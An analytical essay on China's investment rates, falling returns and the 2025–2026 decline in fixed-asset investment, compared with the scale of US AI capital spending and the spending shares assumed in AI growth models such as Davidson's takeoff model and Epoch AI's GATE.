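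Jun Zhang and Tian Zhu argued in 2013 that this was one of several gaps in the consumption data. Household surveys missed spending by the rich, and many business owners charged cars and meals to their companies. Correcting for these gaps raised their estimate of consumption by about 10 percentage points of GDP.

Both errors raise investment's share of GDP and lower household consumption's share. For example, official GDP of 100 might consist of 39 units of household consumption, 17 of government consumption, 42 of investment and 2 of net exports. If 11 units of the investment never happened, and the accounts missed 6 units of housing services consumed by households, true GDP is 95, of which investment is 33 percent and household consumption 47 percent. The 6 units are an assumption, and the correction for investment was estimated for 2016, so these are not figures for today. But with errors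 of that size, household consumption in China would still be 12 percentage points of GDP below the OECD average, and the investment rate would be close to South Korea's in the early 2000s.

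## Returns on Chinese investment and its fall in 2025 and 2026

In 2005 China invested about 40 percent of its GDP, and its capital earned roughly 20 percent a year after depreciation. Twenty years later it was still investing almost 39 percent, but growth had halved, and the return probably had too. Official investment figures then began to fall. In the first ten months of 2026, spending on fixed assets was 8.1 percent lower than a year earlier, and economists disagree about how much of that drop is real.

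### How to measure what capital earns

Bai, Hsieh and Qian (2006), in *The Return to Capital in China*, started from a company that buys a machine. Suppose the machine costs 100 yuan, adds 30 yuan a year to output and loses 10.5 yuan a year to wear. The company earns 19.5 percent, plus any rise in the price of machines relative to other prices. Nobody can observe the 30 yuan for every machine in the country. But capital as a whole earns whatever part of national income does not go to labour, and dividing that sum by the value of the capital stock gives the average. So

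r = α / (K/Y) + (p_K − p_Y) − δ

where r is the real return, α is capital's share of income, K/Y is the value of the capital stock divided by GDP, p_K and p_Y are the growth rates of the prices of capital goods and of all output, and δ is the depreciation rate. Hsieh had used market interest rates to estimate returns in Singapore, but he and his co-authors ruled that method out for China because its financial markets were too undeveloped.

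The table applies the formula to three of the years they covered.

| | Capital's share, % | K/Y | Share ÷ (K/Y), % | Relative price change, % | Depreciation, % | Return, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 47.1 | 1.24 | 38.0 | −1.6 | 10.6 | 25.7 |
| 1998 | 46.9 | 1.57 | 29.9 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 20.2 |
| 2005 | 58.6 | 1.72 | 34.1 | −2.5 | 10.5 | 21.0 |

China's return fell from about 25 percent to 20 percent during the 1990s and then stayed there, even though the investment rate rose by 8 percentage points after 1998. The return was also higher than in most of the 52 economies in the comparison. Bai and colleagues found no evidence of too much investment overall.

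The 2005 return is not directly comparable with earlier ones. Capital's share jumped that year partly because statisticians stopped counting all self-employed income as labor income. With a share of 50 percent, the 2005 return would have been about 16 percent. If the new method is better, capital's share in earlier years was understated, so returns in those years were higher than the table shows and had fallen further by 2005.

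The measured return depends on what one includes. Leaving out urban housing raises it by about 5 percentage points, counting inventories as capital lowers it by about 5, and subtracting taxes lowers it by about 10. Monopoly profits inflate it, as they did in Singapore. If companies charge 10 percent more than their costs, a measured return of 20 percent falls to 14 percent once that markup is removed. The formula also averages the return on old and new capital, so a country can earn 20 percent on average while its latest projects earn nothing.

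### What happened to returns after 2008

Bai and his co-authors later updated their estimates and found that the return fell after 2008. Simple arithmetic suggests that a fall was almost unavoidable. If fixed investment had stayed at 42 percent of GDP from 2005, output had grown at the official rates, and depreciation and relative prices had not changed, the capital-output ratio would have risen from 1.7 to about 2.5 by 2025. If capital earns half of all income and depreciates at 10.5 percent a year, its return in 2025 would be 50 / 2.5 − 10.5, or 9.5 percent, about half of what the same assumptions give for 2005.

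A return of 9.5 percent is still well above the official growth rate of 5 percent, so on this calculation China remains below the golden-rule limit. But a 10 percent markup over costs would bring the return down to about 6 percent, only about one percentage point above growth.

The same assumptions allow rough growth accounting. Between 2005 and 2010, capital grew by about 13 percent a year and output by 11 percent, which leaves 4 or 5 percentage points of output growth to be explained by productivity and additional labour. Between 2019 and 2025, capital grew by almost 7 percent a year and output by 5 percent, which leaves 1.5 points. If output has really grown by only 3 percent a year recently, and capital by 5 percent, the remainder is half a point.

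The IMF also describes aggregate returns as low and productivity as weakening, and blames state-led investment and industrial policy. It estimates that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost about 4 percent of GDP in 2023 and, by sending resources to the wrong firms, lowered GDP by about 2 percent. Chinese officials reject both numbers. They point out that the IMF extrapolated from listed companies, which get more support than others, and the IMF concedes that this may inflate its estimate.

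Critics of China more often cite the incremental capital-output ratio. In *Don’t use GDP to judge China’s strength* (Asia Times, 2026), Daniel Swift of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts it at 3.9 in 2000–07, 7.2 in 2019 and about 8.5 now. The investment rate is about the same as in the early 2000s, so nearly all of that rise comes from slower growth, which has causes besides bad investment.

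Swift also calculates a ratio of 14 to 17 using Rhodium Group's growth estimate of 2.5 to 3 percent for 2025. But Swift keeps the official investment rate, even though Rhodium's growth figure is lower mainly because its investment figure is lower. With investment at 33 percent of GDP, the ratio would be 11 to 13, which is still very high.

### An excess of 10 percent of GDP

Another way to judge whether China invested too much is to compare it with other countries. In 2012, Lee and colleagues used a panel regression, based on data from many countries over many years, to estimate the investment rate expected of a country in China's circumstances. By their figures, China's actual investment was then close to 50 percent of GDP, which exceeded the expected rate by nearly 10 percent of GDP. The gap had built up over a decade, and it was larger and had lasted longer than the excess in other Asian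 economies before the 1997 crisis.

The expected investment rate was therefore about 40 percent of GDP, higher than almost any country has sustained. Even the best-known estimate of Chinese overinvestment implies that most of China's high investment rate was normal for an economy in its position.

A regression of this kind can show that a country's investment is unusually high, but not that it is wasteful. It can also understate the excess. Fast growth normally goes with high investment, so the equation adjusts for growth, but some of China's growth came from its investment, and the adjustment therefore hides part of the excess.

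The main objection is that China still had little capital per worker, so it should have had plenty of good uses for more. Lee and colleagues themselves found that its capital-output ratio was within the normal range for emerging markets. But little capital per worker doesn't guarantee a high return. Suppose a worker in a poor country produces $20,000 a year with $50,000 of capital, and one in a rich country produces $100,000 with $300,000. If capital earns 40 percent of income in both places, its return before depreciation is 16 percent in the poor country, only slightly more than the 13 percent in the rich one, even though the worker there has six times as much capital. Poor schooling, old technology or weak institutions can hold output down no matter how many machines a country buys.

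So the objection holds only if productivity keeps rising to make use of the new capital, as it did in the 2000s. Productivity has grown more slowly since then, and that is a better reason than the regression to think China overinvested.

### Small cities, housing and local debt

Returns seem to have fallen furthest in smaller cities. In *The Chinese Investment Riddle*, Zhang (2025) examined 40 cities and found that investment in third- and fourth-tier cities averaged 58 percent of GDP in 2024, compared with about 40 percent nationally. Cities such as Beijing and Shanghai invested a far smaller share. Cities with higher investment rates tended to have lower total factor productivity (a correlation of −0.62) and, outside the biggest cities, lower retail sales (−0.7).

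These correlations don't show that investment made the cities unproductive. A city that has just built an industrial park has all the capital but little of the output, so its measured productivity falls for a few years even if the park later fills up. Zhang's account of why local governments invested is more worrying. They lost income from land as house prices fell, and stepped up industrial and infrastructure projects to compensate. Many chose the same industries, which led to idle capacity and price wars.

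The excess is easiest to see in housing. Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang estimated in 2020 that property and dependent industries produced 29 percent of China's GDP. They warned that a housing decline could reduce output by a cumulative 5 to 10 percent over several years. The decline began in 2021. The IMF reports that housing investment fell from 12.3 percent of GDP in 2020 to 6.1 percent in 2025, that unsold homes amount to 30 months of sales and that more than half of private developers are in distress. According to Rhodium Group, housing starts have fallen by more than three quarters since their peak in early 2021.

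Total investment fell much less than housing investment over those five years, from 42.3 to 38.8 percent of GDP, because investment outside housing rose from 30.0 to 32.7 percent. Up to 2025, China was shifting investment from housing to factories and infrastructure more than it was cutting investment overall.

Borrowing financed much of this. The combined debt of households, companies and government rose from 272 percent of GDP in 2020 to 299 percent in 2024 and 313 percent in 2025. Over those five years, debt grew by about 155 trillion yuan while annual GDP grew by 36 trillion, which is more than four yuan of new debt for each additional yuan of GDP.

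The weakest borrowers are local government financing vehicles, companies that cities and provinces set up to borrow for infrastructure. China's finance ministry counted 14.3 trillion yuan of hidden local debt at the end of 2023, nearly 11 percent of GDP. The IMF estimates that the vehicles' total debt is about four times that amount, and finds that many don't earn enough to cover their running costs, let alone interest.

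A project that brings in little revenue may still be worthwhile, since much of the benefit can go to others. Bai and colleagues noticed a possible example in the 1990s, when returns fell in services, which include schools and infrastructure, and rose in industry. They suggested that the infrastructure was making industry more profitable. With land sales down, cities have the debt but no good way to collect a share of such benefits.

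The Chinese government is letting local governments replace 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt with official bonds, and says this has cut the interest rate on the swapped debt by more than 2.5 percentage points. The swap lowers interest costs but doesn't increase what the projects funded by the debt earn.

### The fall in fixed-asset investment

China's investment in fixed assets, which is reported monthly, fell by 3.8 percent in 2025, the first annual decline since 1989, according to Sib-at (2026), in *China Fixed Investment Falls 3.8%, Worse than Forecast*. Investment rebounded at the start of 2026, but the rebound was already ending by April, when Caixin Global's *Why China’s Investment Rebound Is Real* (2026) argued that it would last.

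| Change on a year earlier, % | Total | Property development | Infrastructure | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −3.8 | −17.2 | −2.2 | 0.6 |
| January–June 2026 | −5.7 | −18.0 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| January–August 2026 | −7.2 | −19.9 | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| January–October 2026 | −8.1 | −21.6 | −5.1 | −2.9 |

China's fixed-asset investment fell 5.7 percent from a year earlier in the first half of 2026 (Sib-at, *China Fixed Investment Drops 5.7%, Worse than Forecast*, 2026). The state news agency Xinhua put the drop for January to August at 7.2 percent, in *China's fixed-asset investment down 7.2 pct in first eight months* (2026). The drop was the same size through September and reached 8.1 percent through October, as Xinhua reported in *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026). Economists had expected a ten-month fall of 6.9 percent. Yu (2026), in *China's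 Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens*, calculates that investment in October alone was 16.9 percent lower than a year earlier.

The decline has spread beyond property. Investment outside property fell by only 0.5 percent in 2025, so property accounted for about nine-tenths of that year's drop. In the first ten months of 2026, investment outside property fell by 5.1 percent, and property's share of the total decline fell to about half.

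### Why the GDP accounts show less of a decline

The investment rates in earlier sections use gross capital formation, the measure of investment used in GDP. Fixed-asset investment, a separate measure, also includes purchases of land, used machinery and existing buildings. It excludes inventories and projects under 5 million yuan, but includes property development of any size. Its growth rates are not adjusted for inflation.

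Land prices can have a large effect on fixed-asset investment, which includes land purchases, without affecting capital formation, which doesn't. If a developer pays 60 million yuan for a site and 40 million to build on it, fixed-asset investment is 100 million and capital formation is 40 million. If land then costs half as much and the developer builds the same flats, fixed-asset investment drops by 30 percent while capital formation doesn't change.

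Fixed-asset investment has diverged from fixed capital formation before. It rose from 20 percent of GDP in 1981 to almost 50 percent in 2005, while fixed capital formation rose only from 30 percent in 1978 to 42 percent. In 2025 fixed-asset investment instead fell more than fixed capital formation, which slipped 0.8 percent, from 53.5 trillion yuan to 53.0 trillion, according to Trading Economics' *Gross Fixed Capital Formation*.

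From July to November 2025, China's fixed-asset investment was 11 percent lower than a year earlier. Yet in the official accounts, capital formation added 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters. Rhodium Group thinks differences in how the two measures are defined can't explain the gap. It estimates that investment subtracted between 0.7 and 1.2 points from growth in 2025.

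Land doesn't seem to explain the decline in 2026 either. Spending on construction and installation, which doesn't include land, fell by 11.0 percent, while equipment purchases rose by 8.9 percent, according to 中金在线's *2026年1—10月份全国固定资产投资基本情况* (2026), a reprint of the full official release.

The official investment rate for 2026 will depend on whether the fixed-asset investment series or the capital formation series is more accurate. If GDP grows by 5 percent in money terms and capital formation falls as fast as fixed-asset investment, the rate will drop from 38.8 percent to about 34 percent. If capital formation again falls only a fifth as fast, the rate will be about 36 percent. In February, the IMF forecast 38.4 percent.

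### A correction, a policy, better statistics or a limit

The collapse in property explains 2025 well and about half of 2026. The rest needs another cause.

Chinese officials have been campaigning against "involution", their word for ruinous competition between companies that have built too much capacity. They want to reduce capacity in industries such as steel, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, and to stop local subsidies that conflict with national priorities. The Economist's *China’s weak investment numbers may reflect politics, not performance* doubted in late 2025 that the campaign was the main cause of the fall in investment, because investment by carmakers was still growing by 19 percent. Carmakers' investment then fell by 7.9 percent in the first ten months of 2026. But the campaign doesn't explain why investment fell much more in education (15.7 percent) and in public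 facilities such as parks and drains (14.1 percent) than in manufacturing as a whole (2.9 percent).

A shortage of money in local government helps explain the fall in investment. The Economist cites an estimate by Zhao Wei, an economist at a Chinese securities firm, that local governments used about 400 billion yuan more than planned to repay debt in 2025, enough to account for half of that year's slowdown. Investment in roads, water projects and public facilities, which local governments mostly pay for, has fallen by between 11 and 17 percent in 2026.

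Some of the reported decline may not have happened. Andrew Batson of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics suggests that local officials who used to exaggerate investment now have a reason to report honestly, or even to under-report, because Beijing is telling them to build less. If a city invests 80 billion yuan every year but reported 100 billion last year and 80 billion this year, its investment appears to fall by 20 percent. If statisticians discover part of the exaggeration and lower last year's figure to 90 billion, the apparent fall is 11 percent.

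The statistics bureau has been making corrections like this. It says it revised the 2025 figures after changing its methods and inspecting local reports. The revision seems to have been large. The bureau first reported 37.2 trillion yuan of investment for the first nine months of 2025. Its latest release gives 36.5 trillion for the first ten months of 2026, down 8.1 percent from a year earlier, which implies 39.7 trillion for the same months of 2025. That would leave 2.5 trillion for October 2025, compared with an average of 4.1 trillion a month from January to September.

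The monthly pattern is also hard to believe, because building sites don't stop and start so abruptly. Trivium China's *China set for permanently slower investment growth* reports that investment fell 15.1 percent in December 2025. It was growing again in January and February, and by October it was down 16.9 percent.

Still, bad reporting can't fully explain the decline. Housing starts, land sales and borrowing had all weakened by late 2025, and different agencies collect some of those figures. The Economist thought the best evidence against a real collapse was that the government wasn't alarmed. That argument is weaker now, because Beijing has been introducing measures to support investment since August 2026. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, concludes that nobody can separate the causes of the 2025 decline with any confidence. A reasonable guess is that investment is falling in 2026,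 but by less than 8 percent.

China has reached some limits on investment but not others. The country as a whole isn't short of finance, since it saves 42 percent of GDP and companies pay about 3.1 percent interest on new loans. Local governments are short of money because they can no longer sell enough land or borrow as freely as before. In housing the limit is economic, because there are more flats than buyers at current prices.

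As an economy's growth slows, it needs to invest a smaller share of GDP. With a capital-output ratio of 2.5 and depreciation of 10.5 percent, an economy growing by 5 percent a year has to invest 39 percent of GDP to keep the ratio steady, which is almost exactly what China invested in 2025. The IMF expects China's growth to slow to 3.4 percent by 2030. At that rate, 35 percent would be enough, and investing more would push returns down further, but the IMF still projects investment of 39 percent in 2030. If investment does settle around 35 percent, it will roughly match what slower growth requires, though the fall will have come more from a property crash and tight local budgets than from deliberate policy.

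New industries are unlikely to make up for the fall in investment. In the first ten months of 2026, investment rose by 20.5 percent in information services and 13.8 percent in integrated circuits. But using the official input-output tables, Tian, Wright and Feng find in *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth* (2026) that high-technology industries are still too small to replace property and infrastructure.

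### Whether exports or consumption filled the gap

In 2025 China exported most of the output it had stopped investing. Net exports accounted for about a third of that year's growth by official figures and more than half by Rhodium's.

Exports have grown even faster in 2026, rising 17.6 percent in the first ten months, according to the statistics bureau's monthly statement (国家统计局, *10月份国民经济运行总体平稳、向新向优*, 2026). But imports rose 23.6 percent, so the trade surplus in goods grew by only about 0.3 trillion yuan, to 7.2 trillion, while fixed-asset investment fell by 3.2 trillion. Some of the import bill reflects higher prices, so the surplus may have grown more in volume than in value.

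Household spending hasn't made up the difference either. Retail sales of goods and services together rose by 2.5 percent, with services up 4.9 percent.

These figures are very hard to reconcile with official growth of 4.6 percent in the first three quarters. If consumption grew in line with retail sales, it added about 1.4 percentage points to GDP growth in money terms, and the trade surplus added about 0.3 points. If capital formation fell by 8.1 percent, it subtracted 3.1 points. GDP would then have shrunk by more than 1 percent before adjusting for inflation, in a year when both consumer and producer prices were rising. Retail sales leave out rent and most government services, but even if consumption grew twice as fast, nominal GDP would be roughly flat. Either investment has fallen far less than the monthly series shows, or the economy has grown far more slowly than the government reports.

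Both errors may be present, but neither would mean that households were doing well. Shops sold 1.0 percent more goods by value in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, and consumer prices rose 0.9 percent.

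## AI spending in 2024 to 2026 set against the historical rates

Six American technology companies were investing at a combined rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026). Their spending had tripled since the start of 2025. It equals about 3 percent of American GDP, though some of it is unrelated to AI and some goes to other countries. Aschenbrenner used the same percentage in 2024, when he argued that AI investment on this scale had precedents.

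### What Aschenbrenner compared

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness puts AI investment at $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of American GDP. It compares this with the $11 trillion a year that the United States would invest in total at China's rate. A reader could easily conclude that AI spending has room to grow elevenfold.

The United States already invests about 22 percent of its GDP, or about $6 trillion on the GDP figure used to calculate the $11 trillion. Investing at China's rate would therefore add only $5 trillion a year, for AI and everything else. To free that money, the country would have to cut consumption or increase borrowing from abroad by a combined 18 percent of GDP.

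The 3 percent figure also comes from dividing worldwide AI investment by the GDP of a single country. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that the world will invest $1 trillion in AI in 2026, or 0.9 percent of world output. The American share is $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of American GDP.

Some of Aschenbrenner's other precedents are closer comparisons, because each involved a single technology. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took 0.4 percent of American GDP in their peak years. Private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40 percent of a year's GDP, or roughly 4 percent a year. The same 40 percent share of American GDP would also be about $11 trillion, but spread over ten years instead of one.

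His forecasts of AI investment have held up well so far. For 2026, the forecast was too low.

| World AI investment | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Goldman Sachs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | – |
| 2026 | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | about $1.7 trillion |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | – |

The 2028 figure in the last column converts Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.4 percent of world output into dollars. Higher prices may explain part of the difference in 2026, since Klein reports that AI chips and memory are in short supply. To reach $8 trillion in 2030, spending would have to grow by 68 percent a year for four years, and would then equal nearly 6 percent of world output.

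### How much the United States spends on AI

The American national accounts have no line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), reviews the available substitutes and finds problems with each. Data-centre construction leaves out the servers, which cost more than the buildings. Spending on computers includes ordinary office machines. Company accounts include land and projects unrelated to AI, but can miss data centres that the companies lease.

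The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI infrastructure took about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). All computing infrastructure took about 1.5 percent, compared with an average of 0.7 percent in 2015–2022. To estimate AI's share, Epoch AI starts from the national statistics, projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending forward and attributes everything above it to AI. It then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment.

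This method's main weakness is its reliance on the trend. Spending above the trend understates AI spending if companies have put off replacing office computers to pay for AI servers, and overstates it if they have bought more office computers than usual.

Klein's figure of 2.5 percent of GDP for the third quarter of 2026 is much higher than Epoch AI's 0.8 percent partly because it counts all business spending on computers and telecoms equipment, plus data-centre buildings. This spending was stable at 1.3 percent of GDP between 2009 and 2024, so the increase to compare with Epoch AI's figure is 1.2 percentage points. Klein's figure is also two quarters later, and rapid growth in that time could account for much of the remaining gap.

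Goldman Sachs instead starts from company accounts. Its economists take the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and subtract the 2022 level, assuming that nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. They then add other listed and private companies and estimate where the money was spent. These adjustments make a large difference. Analysts expect the American hyperscalers to spend $794 billion in 2026, about $200 billion less than world AI investment and about $200 billion more than AI investment in the United States.

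| | Period | What it counts | % of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | Q1 2026 | AI data centres, servers and networking | 0.8 |
| Klein, increase over 2009–2024 | Q3 2026 | Computers, telecoms equipment, data-centre buildings | 1.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | AI investment located in the United States | 1.8 |
| Klein, total | Q3 2026 | Computers, telecoms equipment, data-centre buildings | 2.5 |
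| Goldman Sachs, forecast | 2027 | AI investment located in the United States | 2.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast | 2028 | AI investment located in the United States | 2.8 |

The two figures of 2.5 percent measure different things. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* gives a higher figure, 3.5 percent of GDP, for data centres, computers and software together, but software makes up most of that total, and Klein finds that software investment has stayed on its pre-ChatGPT trend. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports that analysts expect hyperscalers' spending, including what they build abroad, to equal roughly 3 percent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029.

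US spending on AI in 2026 is roughly 1 to 2 percent of GDP, or about 5 to 10 percent of all US investment.

### A buildout of 3.6 percent of GDP a year

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculates that the data centres developers are planning would cost about $41 billion per gigawatt to build. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the facility and $0.4 billion on power infrastructure.

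Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. At $41 billion each, the first 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. Spending on the later projects before the end of 2032 would bring the total to about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. His March draft put the average at 2.8 percent, based on 200 gigawatts costing $8.2 trillion. The new estimate is higher because it also counts early spending on projects that finish after 2032.

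AI spending would have to rise steeply to average 3.63 percent of GDP over the eight years from 2025 to 2032. If it was about 1 percent of GDP in 2025 and Goldman Sachs is right about the next three years, it would have to average more than 5 percent from 2029 to 2032.

There are good reasons to doubt that it will. Developers announce projects they never build, and some may apply for power in several places before choosing one. Running continuously, 183 gigawatts of capacity would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, while Aschenbrenner puts total American production at about 4,250. The $10.3 trillion is better read as an estimate of what existing plans would cost than as a prediction.

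The table compares the AI buildout with earlier booms in a single kind of investment. The American averages come from the March draft, the British one from Aschenbrenner and the two peaks from Slok.

| | % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| US telecoms, 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
| US electrification, 1905–25 | 1.1 |
| US telecoms, peak in 2000 | 1.2 |
| US interstate highways, 1956–73 | 1.6 |
| US railways, 1865–90 | 2.4 |
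| AI data centres, 2025–32, if built as planned | 3.6 |
| British railways, 1841–50 | about 4 |
| US housing, peak in 2005 | 6.6 |

AI spending in 2026 is already above the telecoms peak but within the range of earlier American booms. Even at 5 percent of GDP, it would be less than Americans invested in housing in 2005. Housing investment started from a much higher normal level, though, so the housing boom required a smaller increase.

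Van Nieuwerburgh also finds that the largest companies can no longer pay for the buildout from their own income. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested about $97 billion in 2020, and by 2025 their capital spending had passed $400 billion a year. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed their combined operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in). They are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures, private lenders and separate companies set up to borrow for a single project.

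Researchers disagree about when this happened. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed's blog, dates the first such quarter to the third of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the third quarter of 2026 on current trends. Companies can keep investing more than they earn by borrowing, and Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's plans that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of computing power. But borrowed money has to come from other people's saving, so the country's saving rate matters more than it did when the companies were spending their own profits.

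### What 5, 10 or 20 percent of GDP would take

If AI spending takes a larger share of output, then other investment, household consumption or government consumption has to take a smaller share, or the country has to import more and borrow the difference.

Suppose the United States invests 22 percent of its GDP, including 2 percent of GDP in AI, and households consume 68 percent. The table shows two extreme ways of funding more AI investment. In the second column, AI displaces other investment and total investment stays at 22 percent. In the next three columns, other investment stays at 20 percent and households consume less. The column of years shows how long household consumption would take to regain its old level if the shift happened all at once and GDP then grew by 2.5 percent a year.

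| AI, % of GDP | Other investment if AI displaces it | Total investment if households consume less | Household consumption | Years to regain old consumption | Similar total investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 68 | – | United States today |
| 5 | 17 | 25 | 65 | 2 | Japan in 2003 |
| 10 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 5 | Japan in 1985 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 50 | 12 | South Korea's peak, China in 2024 |
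| 27 | impossible | 47 | 43 | 19 | Singapore's and China's peaks |

AI spending can displace only a little other investment before it cuts into replacement and repair. Replacing what wears out or becomes obsolete already takes about 16 percent of American GDP a year. If AI took 5 percent of GDP and total investment didn't rise, the 17 percent left for everything else would just about cover that. At 10 percent, a quarter of the wear on houses, roads, factories and other equipment would go unrepaired. At 20 percent, almost all of it would.

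The country could spend more on AI by cutting both other investment and household consumption. If it cut other investment to 16 percent of GDP and consumption to 64 percent, it could raise AI spending to 10 percent, for total investment of 26 percent. No other kind of capital would then grow, which would be unusual to sustain for long, but the country could manage it for a few years.

The cuts in consumption shown in the table would leave Americans far from hunger. With AI at 20 percent of GDP, households would consume about a quarter less than now, but that would still be half of a very large output. How they would feel about the cut depends on how fast AI's share rises. If GDP grows by 2.5 percent a year, the share could rise from 2 to 10 percent over five years while household consumption stayed flat. If the share instead doubled every year, it would reach 16 percent in three years, and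 GDP would have to grow by 8 percent a year to keep consumption from falling. South Korea and Singapore grew that fast while they were raising their investment rates, so their households hardly noticed the shift.

Households would also have to save far more, unless companies or the government saved more instead. Americans saved 4.2 percent of their disposable income in the third quarter of 2025, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Visual Essay* (2026). Disposable income is about three quarters of GDP. To free another 8 percent of GDP for investment, households would have to save about 15 percent of their disposable income. To free another 18 percent, they would have to save about 28 percent, compared with the 32 percent that Chinese households save.

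Companies can do some of the saving. If AI firms earn large profits and reinvest them, their customers and shareholders have in effect done the saving. Foreigners can also provide some of the money, and the United States already invests about 5 percent of GDP more than it saves. Raising AI spending from 2 to 5 percent of GDP entirely with foreign money would increase that gap to 8 percent.

The resemblance to Asian investment rates in the table is also limited to the totals. China divided its 40-odd percent of GDP among factories, infrastructure and housing, none of which took more than about a third of the total. An economy that put 20 percent of GDP into AI would be investing more in one kind of asset than China did in any of its main categories, so China's total is little evidence of whether that asset could still earn a return.

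### Who has made room so far

American consumers have not cut back yet. In the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent and business investment at 12.7 percent, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised the estimate of GDP growth to 4.3 percent.

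Some signs suggest that AI is displacing other investment. Spending on information processing equipment grew at a 37.4 percent rate in the third quarter, while housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres displaced home building, but Wiseman attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Both could be right if borrowing for data centres has pushed up interest rates. However, mortgage rates also respond to inflation, and fighting with Iran has raised energy prices.

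The weakness goes beyond housing. An analyst at the research firm Pantheon calculated that American companies' investment in equipment would be shrinking without AI (Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). This is consistent with AI spending displacing other investment, but also with other companies having few reasons to expand anyway. Neither figure shows what those companies would have invested if nobody had been building data centres.

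Much of the equipment has come from abroad, which has delayed the need to give up other goods and services. Soto and colleagues find that in quarters when imports of computers and parts rose sharply, those imports offset much of the investment's contribution to GDP growth. Because foreign factories made this equipment, American workers and machines could go on making other things. The United States still has to pay for the imports, either with exports or by owing more to foreigners.

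### The shares in models of AI growth

Some models of AI's effect on the economy assume or produce spending shares well above anything in 2026. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes a widely used model of how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. In the model, companies and governments "wake up" to how much they could earn from advanced AI. After that, only the speed at which the world can make more chips limits spending on computing.

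Davidson puts that speed at about 22 percent a year. He averaged the growth rates suggested by the chip manufacturer TSMC's past growth, the rise in countries' munitions output during the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He assumes growth continues at this pace until computing takes 10 percent of world output. If computing started at Goldman Sachs's 0.9 percent and world output grew by 3 percent a year, it would reach 10 percent in about 13 years.

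The hyperscalers' spending has grown far faster than 22 percent a year since 2024, but this doesn't refute Davidson's estimate. He is counting chips, so spending growth that comes from higher prices doesn't count. He also points out that AI chip production can grow quickly for a while as factories switch over from making other chips. His limit applies once AI uses most of the industry's capacity.

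Davidson bases the 10 percent ceiling on wages rather than on historical investment rates. About 60 percent of GDP goes to wages, and he reasons that if AI did the work of human brains, the world might spend a comparable share on renting chips. He then reduces it to 10 percent to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI is cheaper than the people it replaces. (A nearby passage still gives the ceiling as 30 percent, apparently from an earlier version.) This estimates what AI might be worth to its users, without considering whether anyone would save enough to build it. Davidson calls the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The ceiling matters little to his results, because in his model AI usually becomes fully capable before spending gets that high.

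He limits a single training run, the computation that produces one AI model, to about 10 percent of the world's computing power. Combined with the separate 10 percent ceiling, this limits one run to about 1 percent of world output. Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, let spending on a run grow quickly only until it reached 1 percent of American GDP, or about 0.25 percent of world output.

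Epoch AI's *GATE* model (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a planner who divides the world's output each year between consumption, AI and other investment to maximize the value of households' consumption over time. More computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the standard settings, the model's planner invests 24 percent of world output in AI in the first year, or $25 trillion for 2025. Goldman Sachs estimates that the world invested about $0.8 trillion in AI in total from 2023 through 2025.

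The planner invests so much because full automation would produce the value that workers worldwide now earn, around $50 trillion a year. Reaching full automation even one year sooner could therefore justify spending tens of trillions of dollars.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the result less extreme. They first assumed that the planner ignores much of the benefit that AI research brings to others, as a private company would. This barely changed the first year's investment. When they also had the planner assume a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, investment fell to about 15 percent of world output.

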